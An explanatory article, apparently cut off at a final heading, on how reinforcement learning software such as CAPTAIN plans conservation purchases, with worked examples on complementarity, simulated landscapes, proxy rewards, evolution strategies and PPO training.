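# Reinforcement learning for conservation planning, and the problem of optimising the wrong proxy

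## The planning problem and the idea of reinforcement learning

Conservation planners decide which places to protect or restore, and in what order, with a budget that covers only some of them. They divide a region into planning units, such as grid cells or land parcels, and choose among hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of these. The units differ in price and in the species they hold, but many have species in common, so the value of buying one depends on which others the planner buys. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to take actions that earn a high score. Since 2022 researchers have applied it to conservation planning, chiefly in the software CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence), which Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Improving biodiversity protection through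 artificial intelligence*. Such a program maximises whatever score its designers choose. If they choose hectares protected when they want fewer extinctions, the program may protect many hectares but prevent few extinctions.

Research on this decision is much older than CAPTAIN. In *Core concepts of spatial prioritisation in systematic conservation planning*, Kukkala and Moilanen (2012) trace the field to the early 1990s, when researchers observed that governments had mostly placed reserves ad hoc, for their special location or scenery. Systematic conservation planning instead uses explicit goals, data and a repeatable procedure. In one eleven-stage version, planners first delimit the region, consult stakeholders and gather data. They then set a numerical target for each species and check how much the existing reserves already contain. In the ninth stage, which specialists call spatial conservation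 prioritisation, they calculate which places to add. This is the part that planning software addresses. In the last stages, planners carry out the plan and look after the reserves.

### Complementarity

Suppose that a region has four sites and eight species, numbered 1 to 8.

| Site | Cost | Species present | Number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
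| C | 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 5, 6 | 2 |

A planner who ranks sites by number of species buys A and B for 9 and protects five species, because B has exactly the same species as A. Buying A and C costs 7 and protects all eight. Complementarity is how much a site adds to the sites already chosen. Once the planner owns A, site B adds no species, C adds three and D adds one. A site's complementarity changes as the planner buys other sites. D would add two species to an empty network, but none to a network of A and C.

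According to *Rarity-Weighted Richness*, conservation biologists have known for more than thirty years that choosing the richest sites first gives poor results. Kukkala and Moilanen credit the first use of complementarity in planning to Kirkpatrick, who worked on endemic species in Tasmania. He saw that the second site in a one-off ranking could duplicate the first, so he recalculated the ranking after each choice.

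Moilanen has argued that complementarity is a property of good solutions rather than the defining idea of the field, as many authors treat it. Some optimisation methods propose an entire network at once and never calculate what a single site adds. In his view, complementarity results from requiring a plan to cover every species without paying twice for the same thing. Moilanen wants planners to evaluate all actions across a landscape jointly, including their long-term effects on one another. This is much harder than counting new species, and CAPTAIN attempts something close to it by simulating a whole landscape through time.

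### Two standard problems and three programs

Planners usually pose the choice in one of two forms. Write xⱼ = 1 if the planner selects unit j and xⱼ = 0 if not. Let cⱼ be the cost of unit j, rᵢⱼ the amount of species i that it contains, and tᵢ the target for species i, meaning the amount that the whole network must contain. The minimum-set problem asks for the cheapest network that meets every target:

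minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ  subject to  Σⱼ rᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ tᵢ for every species i.

With a target of one site per species, the answer in the example is sites A and C, at a cost of 7. Every solution must include C because it is the only site with species 7 and 8. Planners call such a site irreplaceable.

The maximum-coverage problem fixes the budget instead. Let B be the money available, and let yᵢ = 1 if the network meets the target for species i and 0 if it does not. The planner then wants to

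maximise Σᵢ yᵢ  subject to  Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ ≤ B  and  Σⱼ rᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ tᵢyᵢ for every species i.

With a budget of 5, the best purchase is A and D, which together hold six species. With a budget of 7, it is A and C, without D. The best plan for a small budget is therefore not always part of the best plan for a larger one. *Rarity-Weighted Richness* recommends the minimum-set form for comprehensive long-term plans, and maximum coverage for short-term plans whose funds cannot meet every target.

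Marxan, the most widely used program, uses simulated annealing to search for a low-cost network that meets the targets. This method makes random changes to a candidate network and gradually becomes stricter about which changes it accepts. *Incorporating ecological functions in conservation decision making* describes Marxan's score as the cost of the selected units plus a weighted penalty for each missed target, so lower is better. Zonation starts from the full landscape and repeatedly removes the grid cell whose loss does least harm, producing a ranking of every cell. According to *Threats from urban expansion, agricultural transformation and forest loss*, Zonation adjusts the value of the remaining cells based on how much of each species' distribution is left. The software package prioritizr solves these problems by integer programming, an exact method whose solutions are guaranteed to be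 optimal or within a stated distance of the optimum.

Schuster, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *Exact integer linear programming solvers outperform simulated annealing*, planned reserves for 72 bird species in the Pacific Northwest using both exact solvers and Marxan, which relies on simulated annealing. The exact solvers' plans were cheaper than Marxan's best by a median of 12.6%, and by $55 million in one scenario with a target of 30% for each species. Exact solvers therefore set a higher standard than Marxan for static problems. They can also handle large maps. *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves* uses prioritizr to solve minimum-set problems over 145,894 planning units for its global ocean plans.

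### Why the order of purchases matters

Both standard problems assume that all the land is bought at once and that the landscape does not change. Kukkala and Moilanen list this as a weakness of cost-efficiency as a criterion, because it assumes that no species declines before the plan takes effect. In practice, funding arrives year by year, and people continue to clear land in the meantime.

In the four-site example, suppose the planner receives 5 in the first year and 2 in the second, and can save unspent money. Loggers will clear C between the two years unless the planner buys it. A planner who wants the most species in the first year buys A and D, which hold six species, and cannot add to that with the second payment. A planner who buys only A and saves the remaining 1 would have enough for C in the second year, but C is gone by then, so the planner buys D and also ends with six. A planner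 who buys C first has only three species after the first year, but the 2 left over and the second payment are enough to buy A, and the final network holds all eight. If the loggers would clear A instead, the right order is A and then C. The minimum-set answer is A and C in both cases, but it does not specify which to buy first.

Planning studies seldom deal with this. *An assessment of the state of conservation planning in Europe* (Jung, Alagador and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 266 studies and found that 87% used only present-day data on biodiversity, land use and climate. Part of the difficulty is that a threat can count for or against protecting a site. Most planners take high vulnerability as a reason to act quickly, but Kukkala and Moilanen also report the argument that planners should avoid highly vulnerable areas because protection may fail there.

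Planners can update their data and rerun Marxan each year, as Silvestro and colleagues acknowledge, and recent extensions of Marxan handle varying probabilities of threat. Cho and Hanson's *robust.prioritizr* extends prioritizr to handle uncertain forecasts of where suitable habitat will be as the climate changes. But rerunning a static program each year produces a series of plans, each made as if no others would follow. The logging example needs a rule that takes next year's budget and losses into account when choosing this year's purchase.

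### The Markov decision process

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model for a sequence of choices under uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) explains it for ecologists. Each term in the model has a clear counterpart in conservation.

The state, sₜ, describes the landscape at time step t: which species live where, how heavily people disturb each cell, the climate, the price of each unit, what is already protected and how much money remains. The action, aₜ, is what the planner does at that step, such as protecting one unit or saving the money. The transition is the rule, usually partly random, that turns the present state and action into the next state. It covers the growth and spread of populations and the advance of roads and logging. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the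 present state and action, so the state has to include the remaining budget and the map of existing reserves. Without them the planner could not tell what is still possible.

The reward, r(sₜ, aₜ), is the number the planner receives at each step, for instance the change in how many species survive. The policy, π, is the rule that turns what the planner observes into an action. It differs from a plan in that a plan lists the sites to buy, whereas a policy also covers what to do if C burns down or the price of A doubles. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one complete run from the first time step to the last, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

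J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],  with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Here H is the number of time steps, E is the average over the possible random outcomes, and the discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) sets how much later rewards count. When γ = 1, a species saved in the last year counts as much as one saved in the first.

Planners rarely see the whole state. A survey may list the species in a cell without counting individuals, and it may miss some species. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues therefore use the "partially observable" version of the model, in which the policy acts on an observation rather than the true state. Similarly, CAPTAIN's planner starts without information on how sensitive each species is to disturbance, which would take targeted experiments to measure.

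With four sites and two years, the best policy can be found by working backwards from the final year. This method, called dynamic programming, becomes impractical as the number of states grows. A landscape of 100 planning units, the number in one of the CAPTAIN simulations, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible maps of protected and unprotected units, even without counting the animals and trees in them. Instead of listing every state, a reinforcement learning program acts in a simulated landscape, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy towards the behaviour that earned more, over thousands or millions of steps. When a neural network represents the policy, the program can apply what it has learned to states it has not encountered, though nothing guarantees that it will do so well. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues stress that much depends on the design of the simulation, the choice of algorithm and the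 computing power available. Reinforcement learning also lacks the certificate of optimality that prioritizr provides for static problems.

One test of the approach used a problem with a known answer. In a simple fishery, the state is the size of the fish stock, the action is the year's quota and the reward is the catch. Mathematicians have proved that the best policy is to stop fishing when the stock is below a certain level and to catch only the excess when it is above. The learning program had no access to the equations of population growth, but its total reward across 100 simulated runs was indistinguishable from the optimum. Its policy still kept the stock slightly too high, and its quotas were furthest from the optimum for very large stocks, which the simulation rarely produced. A high total reward is therefore weak evidence about what a policy will do in situations that were rare in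 training, and for a conservation planner those may include the extreme years that matter most.

### Goals and proxies

This scheme depends on the reward, which somebody has to define as a number. The goal is the outcome people want, which in conservation is usually fewer extinctions. A proxy, which conservation papers often call a surrogate, is a measurable quantity that a planner optimises in place of the goal. Common proxies are protected area, stored carbon and the number of species inside reserves.

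Planners have good reasons for using proxies. Extinctions are rare in any one region and happen slowly. The last adults of a long-lived tree, for example, may stand for decades after the final seedling has died. Extinctions are also hard to confirm, since failing to find a species does not prove that it has gone. A planner who waited for extinctions before judging a purchase would spend the whole budget first. Living populations are hard to count too. Monitoring is slow and expensive to repeat across places and years, as *An African perspective to biodiversity conservation in the twenty-first century* observes, and a global assessment of reptiles had its largest gaps in Central Africa. By contrast, a government can measure protected area from a map.

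There is no agreed substitute. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) cites a compendium of more than 570 biodiversity metrics. A metric also does not always track what it stands for. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) warns that land classed as protected is not necessarily well funded or well managed. Jung and colleagues repeat a related complaint from critics of area targets in public policy, that such targets direct effort towards the means, protection, and away from the end.

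The four-site example shows how a proxy can change the decision even when the planner calculates correctly. Suppose the sites are equal in size and the budget is 4. A planner who maximises protected area buys C and D, which have four species between them. A planner who maximises the number of species buys only A, which has five species in half the area.

The second planner also uses a proxy. Kukkala and Moilanen separate representation, the presence of a species within the chosen areas, from persistence, its survival there over the long term. Local populations die out, empty sites fill again and ranges move, so a species that a reserve contains today may be missing from it in thirty years. A simulation can run those thirty years quickly and count the surviving species, and CAPTAIN can use that count as its reward. The count is exact for the simulated species, but how well it represents extinctions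 in a real forest depends on whether the simulated species die, reproduce and spread as the real ones do.

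## The simulated landscape in which the planner is trained

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and no government can buy land for thirty years, count the extinctions and start again with the same forests, so the planner is trained in simulation. To train a policy for the 2026 restoration version of CAPTAIN, Silvestro and colleagues ran eight simulated landscapes in parallel through 5,000 rounds of training. Each run had 30 time steps, each roughly a year, so the training covered 40,000 runs and 1.2 million steps.

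CAPTAIN's planner learns in a simulated landscape because historical records are inadequate for training it and managers generally avoid experiments on real land when the stakes are high. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* that records pair each past situation only with the action people took, so they show little about what other actions would have done. Hospitals have decades of data on patients, treatments and outcomes, enough for researchers to train a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, but few ecological datasets are nearly as extensive.

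### One time step in the 2022 model

The original CAPTAIN simulation follows individual organisms on a grid of cells. It can include thousands of species and millions of individuals. During each time step some individuals die, others replace them, and some offspring disperse to other cells.

Increasing human disturbance raises each species' death rate according to how sensitive the species is, and reduces the carrying capacity, the number of individuals a cell can support. The ecologist Dornelas treats these as different types of disturbance. Hunting, for example, mainly kills animals, whereas paving over a field also removes the space where others could replace them.

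Temperatures also rise during the simulation, with short-term swings that represent extreme weather. Individuals are more likely to die where the climate no longer suits their species, and species that tolerate warmth replace them, so ranges shift, shrink or expand.

The planner surveys the landscape and can then protect one planning unit per step, if the budget allows. Disturbance in that unit immediately falls to a low level chosen by the researchers and never rises again. The researchers can also add a buffer of weaker protection along the unit's edge, since the margins of real reserves are more exposed. Protection does not stop the warming or bring back species already lost from the unit. Those species can return only by spreading from neighbouring cells.

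In one run by Silvestro and colleagues, the planner protected ten units that together contained 447 species, but only 421 species survived to the end. The researchers attribute the difference to climate change. At least 26 protected species therefore went extinct, and a score based on the contents of reserves would have counted them as successes. The species that went extinct tended to have small initial ranges, small populations and low or intermediate resilience.

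### The population equation of the restoration version

The 2026 version uses a single equation to update the number of individuals of each species in each cell:

N(t) = min( N(t−1) × (1 − S×δ) × G + I, K )

- N(t) is the number of individuals at time step t, and N(t−1) is the number one step earlier.
- δ is the disturbance in the cell, from 0 to 1.
- S is the species' sensitivity to disturbance, also from 0 to 1. The product S×δ is the fraction of the population that disturbance kills in one step.
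- G is the growth rate, which is always above 1. With G = 1.2, an undisturbed population grows by a fifth per step.
- I is the number of individuals arriving from other cells. The model treats every species as a plant, so dispersal adds seedlings to one cell without removing their parents from another.
- K is the carrying capacity, which is the species' maximum abundance multiplied by the suitability of the cell, from 0 to 1.
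- "min" means the smaller of the two quantities, so the population cannot exceed K.

For example, a tree species might have S = 0.5, G = 1.2 and a maximum abundance of 100. In a cell with a suitability of 0.8, its carrying capacity would be 80. The cell might start with 60 trees and receive two seedlings at every step.

| | No disturbance (δ = 0) | Disturbance of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 |
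| Step 1 | 60 × 1.2 + 2 = 74 | 60 × 0.7 × 1.2 + 2 = 52.4 |
| Step 2 | 74 × 1.2 + 2 = 90.8, reduced to 80 | 52.4 × 0.7 × 1.2 + 2 = 46.0 |

The disturbed population keeps falling until it levels off at 12.5, where the two arriving seedlings replace the losses. Without them it would fall towards zero. A population can sustain itself without arrivals only if (1 − S×δ) × G is at least 1, which for this tree means a disturbance of no more than a third. If the planner restores the disturbed cell after the second step and δ drops to 0, the population reaches 80 again in three more steps. But if the species has already disappeared from the cell, N is zero and growth cannot begin until seeds arrive from elsewhere.

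This equation is simpler than the 2022 model. Disturbance kills individuals but no longer lowers the carrying capacity, so a species with S = 0 can reach its natural maximum even where δ = 1, the value the researchers give to cities. Each species also has its own limit, regardless of how many individuals of other species are present, so trees do not compete for light or space. The equation also ignores age, counting a seedling as much as a mature tree. Silvestro and colleagues acknowledge that carbon may therefore accumulate faster in the simulation than in a real forest, and note that the giant timber trees of the genus *Cariniana* take decades to mature.

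### From invented species to the Atlantic Forest

The researchers trained the restoration policies on a simulated landscape of 128 × 128 cells, with the real coastline, elevation and climate of part of Central and South America. The species, disturbance and costs are invented and differ from run to run. To apply the policies to the Atlantic Forest of eastern South America, the researchers divided the forest into 16,376 cells, each 10 km across, and replaced most of the invented inputs with data.

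| Input | Training landscape | Atlantic Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Where each species can live | Random location and climatic tolerance | Species distribution models for 3,885 trees and shrubs |
| Disturbance | Random pattern, lower on high ground | Land-cover maps |
| Cost of restoration | Disturbance multiplied by a random pattern | Average of travel time, elevation and crop value |
| Initial extinction risk | Formula based on range size, sensitivity and disturbance | Red List assessments, with random values for missing species |
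| Growth rate | Random, by growth form | Random, by growth form |
| Sensitivity to disturbance | Random | Random, with the highest values for large trees |

A species distribution model is a statistical estimate of where a species can live. To build one, the researchers compared the climate at places where people had recorded the species with the climate at background points nearby. They began with 722,448 records of 4,948 species. They dropped 212 species with fewer than three records, and another 851 whose models performed poorly. The simulated forest therefore lacks about a fifth of the species in the data, and the ones with the fewest records probably include some of the rarest. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower totals, 3,789 species and 16,263 cells.)

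The researchers gave each type of land cover a disturbance score: 0 for forest and grassland, 0.3 for secondary forest, which has regrown after clearing, 0.5 for plantations, 0.7 for cropland and 1 for urban areas. The disturbance of a cell is its average score, weighted by area. A cell that is half forest and half cropland scores 0.35, and so does a cell that is 70% plantation and 30% forest. The equation therefore gives a species the same death rate in both cells, even though the first has 50 square kilometres of forest in which a sensitive tree might escape disturbance altogether.

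Costs are also approximate. The researchers calculated the cost of each area by averaging travel time to the nearest town, elevation, and the value of crops grown there, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Travel time and elevation represent the difficulty of the work, and crop value represents the income that farmers would lose. By this formula, the most valuable farmland in the region would cost 0.33 if it lay at sea level beside a town, while a remote mountaintop without crops would cost 0.67. Silvestro and colleagues acknowledge that accurate costs would require data on replanting, fencing, removal of invasive species and long-term management.

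Red List assessments provide the initial extinction risk of each species. For species without a usable assessment, the researchers drew a category at random, in proportion to how common each category was among the assessed species. Much of the simulated biology is still invented, because the growth rates and sensitivities are also random.

### Assumptions about protection and risk

Both versions assume that a purchase works immediately and completely. In the Atlantic Forest runs, the disturbance of a restored cell drops to 0 in one step, although the researchers' land-cover scale gives established forest a score of 0 and regrown forest 0.3. If restoration reduced the disturbance in the worked example from 0.6 to 0.3 instead of to 0, the population would reach 55 after three steps, not 80.

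Real protection can also fail because people do not comply with it. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues acknowledge that spatial planning often takes local compliance for granted, and cite discrepancies between the protection that governments report and what they carry out. A simulator that omits these failures overstates the benefit of every purchase, especially where rules are hard to enforce.

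The simulation may also omit displaced pressure. Loggers who lose access to one forest may move to the next, and farmers who sell a field may clear another. A planner cannot learn to avoid this effect if it never encounters it in training. The restoration paper includes the expense of "displacing or removing the cause of disturbance" in the cost of a cell, but its main text has no rule for where a displaced activity goes, and the main text of the 2022 paper does not mention the problem. Suppose the planner restores the cell with a disturbance of 0.6, and half of that pressure moves to a neighbouring cell where disturbance was 0.3. Disturbance in the neighbouring cell rises to 0.6, and under the equation, a tree population that had been growing by 2% per step, apart from new arrivals, starts to shrink by 16% per step.

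The Atlantic Forest runs also assume that disturbance stays constant wherever the planner does nothing. Without restoration, the simulated forest is in equilibrium and no species declines. No site faces a deadline like the one in the four-site logging example, so the planner has no reason to prioritise sites by how urgent the threat is.

The rules for extinction risk are also generous. A species moves down one risk category when the restored cells it occupies amount to 10% of its natural range, two at 25%, three at 50% and four at 80%. A shrinking range can move it back up. Many species already live in a cell when the planner restores it, and the cell counts towards their total at once, so a species can change from Endangered to Vulnerable before its population has grown.

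The random sensitivities make the results uncertain but don't clearly favour the planner. Their distribution is U-shaped, with about a fifth of species below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. With a disturbance of 0.6 and G = 1.2, a tree species with S = 0.1 increases by about 13% per step, while one with S = 0.9 declines by 45%. Silvestro and colleagues repeated the analysis 30 times with new random values for sensitivity, growth and missing Red List categories. When the policy aimed only to reduce extinction risk and cost, the areas chosen in different runs overlapped by 74%, so about a quarter of the choice depended on unmeasured values. The overlap was 94% when the policy aimed at carbon and cost.

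### Optimal in the simulator, poor outside it

These assumptions can change which purchase is best. Suppose a tree species with S = 0.5 and G = 1.2 grows in equal numbers in two cells, which have the same cost and carrying capacity and receive no seedlings from elsewhere. One cell is mostly farmland, with a disturbance of 0.7, and its population shrinks by 22% per step. The other is logged forest, with a disturbance of 0.4, and its population shrinks by 4% per step. The planner can restore only one. If restoration removes all disturbance, the farmland is the better purchase, because the tree would soon vanish there if left unrestored but can survive much longer in the logged forest.

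If restoration in the field lowers disturbance by only 0.3, disturbance on the farmland falls to 0.4 and the population there still shrinks by 4% per step. The population in the logged forest shrinks at the same rate, so the tree slowly disappears from both cells, even though buying the farmland is the optimal policy in the simulator. Restoring the logged forest instead would have lowered disturbance there to 0.1, and its population would have grown by 14% per step.

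Computer scientists call the difference between performance in simulation and in reality the "sim2real" gap. According to Chapman and colleagues, a program trained in a single environment rarely works well after even small changes to that environment. It may adapt to incidental details such as the units of measurement or the length of an episode. Training in many environments reduces this problem, and CAPTAIN's training varies the species, disturbance and costs at random.

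Silvestro and colleagues also tested the restoration policies in 100 other simulated regions of different sizes, locations and resolutions. The broad results were similar, but the changes in extinction risk were less consistent than in the region used for training. They therefore trained the policies further on the Atlantic Forest data before using them there. In all 100 regions, restoration worked as CAPTAIN assumes, so the test measures how well a policy performs on a new map but cannot detect errors in the population equation or in the assumed effect of restoration. Finding those errors would require repeated counts of plants at real restored sites.

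Researchers can train the planner under harsher conditions. Chapman and colleagues describe robust methods, which are designed to find policies that work well across a wide range of possible environments, and adversarial methods, in which a second program alters the environment to make the planner fail. For CAPTAIN, this could mean training runs in which some reserves fail or logging moves to neighbouring land. Silvestro and colleagues note that the software can already model gradual or partial removal of disturbance, although their experiments assumed immediate and complete restoration.

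## How the planner scores sites and learns

Even when researchers have written every rule of a simulated landscape themselves, they can calculate the exact best policy for only about a dozen sites, because the number of possible states grows too quickly. *Dynamic minimum set problem for reserve design* (Bonneau, Sabbadin and colleagues, 2018) models each site as available, reserved or lost to development, so a region of n sites has up to 3ⁿ possible states, or 59,049 for ten sites.

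Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end, must calculate a value for each of these states. In each state it compares all affordable purchases, and for each purchase it averages over every combination of sites that developers could take before the next decision. There can be nearly 2ⁿ combinations. Bonneau and colleagues cite exact solutions for 10 and 12 sites. Faster computers could handle only a few more sites, because each extra site triples the number of states.

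Researchers were therefore approximating the answer long before CAPTAIN. The simplest rules are myopic, in that the planner buys whichever site adds most today, as if the landscape would never change. In 2007, Moilanen and Cabeza published a method that first chooses a whole network of sites, then looks for the order of purchase that would lose least to developers. In the same year, Sabbadin, Spring and Rabier used simulated futures to estimate how good each state was, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Their method allowed only one purchase per step and did not guarantee how close the result was to the optimum.

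Bonneau and colleagues proposed a rule that scores each site by how much of each habitat it adds for its cost. The rule multiplies each habitat's contribution by a weight, and a search program looks for the weights that do best across many simulated futures. They tested it on nine sites, few enough to calculate the optimum. Each site cost 1, the planner could buy one per year, and missing a habitat target added a penalty of 18. The optimal policy had an expected cost of 4.76, compared with 5.04 for the rule with tuned weights, about 6.1 for the rule without them, and 7.02 for rerunning Marxan every year. When developers favoured sites with the rarer habitat, all the expected costs rose, but the tuned rule stayed within about 7% of the optimum.

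### From features to a score

CAPTAIN also scores every site and tunes the weights in simulation, but it calculates the score with a neural network. The program first condenses the survey data for each planning unit into a few numbers, called features. In the 2022 version, these include how many of the unit's species are not yet in any reserve, how many are rare, and what share of the remaining budget the unit would cost.

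The four sites from the earlier example show how a decision works. The planner has 7 to spend, and species 7 and 8 count as rare because only site C has them. Suppose that training has produced a very simple rule:

score = 0.5 × unprotected species + 1 × rare species − 2 × (cost ÷ remaining budget)

| Site | Unprotected species | Rare species | Cost ÷ budget | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
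| A | 5 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.36 | 17% |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 13% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.43 | 2.64 | 61% |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 9% |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).

During training, the planner draws a site at random with these probabilities. It usually buys C but buys D about one time in eleven, so it also learns from the results of buying D. After training, it always takes the site with the highest probability. Here it buys C, has 4 left, and recalculates the features. Site B is now too expensive, D would add only species 5, and A would add five species. The scores are 0.5 for A and 0 for D, so the planner buys A, and the network then holds all eight species.

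A real CAPTAIN network has at least one hidden layer between the features and the score. In the 2022 version, each node in this layer computes its own weighted sum of the features and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. This lets features interact, so a node might respond to rare species only in cheap units.

The restoration version has 16 features per cell:

- the disturbance in the cell, and the average for the block of 5 × 5 cells around it;
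- the carbon that the cell could still gain, and the average for the same block;
- the numbers of Critically Endangered, Endangered, Vulnerable and Near Threatened species in the cell, and the average numbers of Critically Endangered and Endangered species in the block;
- for each of the five Red List categories, the number of species in the cell that occur in no restored cell;
- the cost of the cell.

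The network that processes the inputs is tiny by modern machine-learning standards. Its two hidden layers have three and two nodes, which makes 56 connection weights (16 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2). Silvestro and colleagues tried a larger network and found no significant improvement.

The network can be this small because it scores every cell with the same weights. A larger map therefore does not need a larger network. Sharing weights also lets researchers train a policy on one grid and use it on another, as they did with the simulated landscape and the Atlantic Forest. But the network loses most of its information about location, and the 5 × 5 averages restore only some of it.

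The features also omit which species a cell contains. Two cells that each have one Endangered species can receive the same score even if one of those species grows in fifty other cells and the other grows nowhere else. The counts of species missing from restored cells measure complementarity only crudely, because a species drops out once it occurs in a single restored cell, however few individuals live there.

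Even so, the 2022 features were enough for the policy to learn complementarity. In the run where its ten reserves contained 447 species, none of the 10,000 random sets of ten units that Silvestro and colleagues drew contained as many. Some of the units the policy chose had only intermediate numbers of species, but those species were different from the ones already protected.

### What repeated surveys add

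The quality of the surveys limits the quality of the features. Silvestro and colleagues trained the 2022 planner to minimise species loss under three survey schemes and tested each on 250 simulated landscapes. They compared the results with a random policy that bought unprotected units with equal probability.

| Survey scheme | Information | Average reduction in species loss compared with random | Simulations in which it beat random |
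|---|---|---|---|
| Full recurrent monitoring | Species and population sizes at every step | 26% | 97.2% |
| Citizen science | Presence or absence at every step, with errors | 24.9% | 97.2% |
| Full initial monitoring | Species and population sizes at the first step only, without errors | 20% | 91.2% |

Repeating the survey helped the planner more than counting individuals accurately did. A planner with only an initial survey relies on increasingly outdated data, and may buy a unit to protect species that disappeared from it years earlier. Repeated surveys also record changes in relative abundance, which give the network indirect evidence of how sensitive each species is to disturbance.

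This is encouraging for regions that rely on volunteers, but every survey scheme in the experiment cost the same. The results therefore show the benefit of better information, but not whether it is worth money that an agency could otherwise spend on land. The advantage of repeated surveys also depends on how quickly the landscape changes, and in these simulations disturbance and temperature rise throughout. Silvestro and colleagues note that the trees of an old-growth forest may change little over decades, whereas alpine meadows and shallow seas can change drastically.

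### Evolution strategies

The weights in the network start out uninformative, and CAPTAIN's original training method, evolution strategies, improves them by trial and error. One round, or epoch, has five steps:

1. Make several copies of the network and add small random numbers to the weights of each copy.
2. Run a complete episode with each copy and record its return. Different processors can do this in parallel.
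3. Update a running average of the returns from this and earlier epochs.
4. Subtract the running average from each copy's return, multiply the difference by the random numbers added to that copy, and average the results over all copies.
5. Add a fraction of this average to the original weights.

If θ stands for the weights, εₚ for the random numbers added to copy p, Rₚ for its return, R̄ for the running average, P for the number of copies and λ for the learning rate (0.1 in the 2022 version), the update is

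θ ← θ + λ × (1/P) Σₚ (Rₚ − R̄) εₚ.

Suppose one weight is 0.5, the reward is the number of surviving species, and the running average is 400. Four copies add 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 to the weight, and 410, 404, 396 and 390 species survive, respectively. The products in step 4 are 2, 0.4, 0.4 and 2, with an average of 1.2. The weight therefore rises by 0.12 to 0.62, towards the values used by the copies in which more species survived.

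This method only needs a way to run the simulation and read off the return, not an equation that links the weights to the outcome. It works even when the planner always takes the highest-ranked cells, as in the restoration version, which restores the top 100 at every step. In that case, all the exploration comes from the random changes to the weights.

The drawback of evolution strategies is that each copy of the policy receives only one number, its return, for an entire episode. A restoration policy chooses 3,000 cells over 30 steps, and the return doesn't show which choices mattered. If a copy makes an excellent choice in the third step but wastes the rest of its budget, its return is below average and the update moves away from all its choices, including the excellent one. These mistakes cancel out over many copies, but only after many complete simulations.

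### PPO and the credit for each decision

Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, replaced evolution strategies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) in a newer version of CAPTAIN. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return that the planner can still expect from the current state. After each decision the program compares this prediction with what happened:

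δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(s) is the critic's prediction for state s, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. If the critic predicted 10, the planner then received a reward of 2, and the critic now predicts 9, δ is 2 + (0.99 × 9) − 10 = 0.91, which means the decision turned out better than predicted.

Some consequences take longer to appear, so the program adds the values of δ from later steps, each with about 6% less weight than the one before. The total is the decision's advantage. Training makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in one update. In this version, moving a decision's probability more than 20% in the favoured direction brings no further gain.

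PPO therefore requires a probability for every decision, and CAPTAIN's usual way of choosing cells does not supply one. When the planner takes the K highest-ranked cells, a slight change in the scores either leaves the selection exactly as it was or abruptly swaps one cell for another. Neither gives the program a slope to follow. Quintero Ossa and colleagues solved this with Plackett-Luce sampling, in which the planner draws K cells one after another, applying the softmax each time to the cells that remain. The log-probability of the whole selection is

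log π(a | s) = Σᵢ log [ exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ) ],

where i runs over the K draws and j over the cells still available at each draw.

Suppose three cells, X, Y and Z, have scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1. If K = 2, the planner draws X first with probability 6/10. Y and Z remain, with exponentials of 3 and 1, so it draws Y next with probability 3/4. The probability of drawing X and then Y is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and its logarithm is about −0.80. If this selection has a positive advantage, the program can raise its probability by increasing the scores of X and Y relative to Z. After training, the planner takes the K cells with the highest scores instead of drawing at random.

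The sum becomes unmanageable for large selections. If an update raises the probability of each draw by just 0.1%, the probability of a 50-cell selection rises by about 5%, but a 1,000-cell selection becomes about 2.7 times as likely, far beyond PPO's limit of 20%. This version of CAPTAIN had selected 1,000 cells per step when trained with evolution strategies. Quintero Ossa and colleagues reduced the number to 50 for PPO.

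The reward also had to change. It originally combined changes in extinction risk with a penalty for cost. Under PPO, the critic mostly learned how the value of a typical cell changed over an episode, and the advantages shrank almost to zero. The new reward is the ecological value of the chosen cells minus the average value of the cells still available. A random choice scores about zero, so the reward measures how much the planner's selection contributed. A fixed limit on the number of cells enforces the budget separately.

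The new reward is not equivalent to the old one, because each purchase changes the average of the remaining cells, which is subtracted from the value of the next purchase. Suppose three cells have values of 9, 5 and 1, and the planner buys the best two, one at a time. If it buys the 9 first, it earns 9 − 5 = 4 and then 5 − 3 = 2, a total of 6. If it buys the 5 first, it earns 0 and then 9 − 5 = 4, a total of 4. The planner ends up with the same two cells either way, but the reward favours buying the more valuable one first. That is the wrong order if loggers are about to clear the less valuable one, unless the measure of ecological value already reflects the threat.

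### Predicting a range of outcomes

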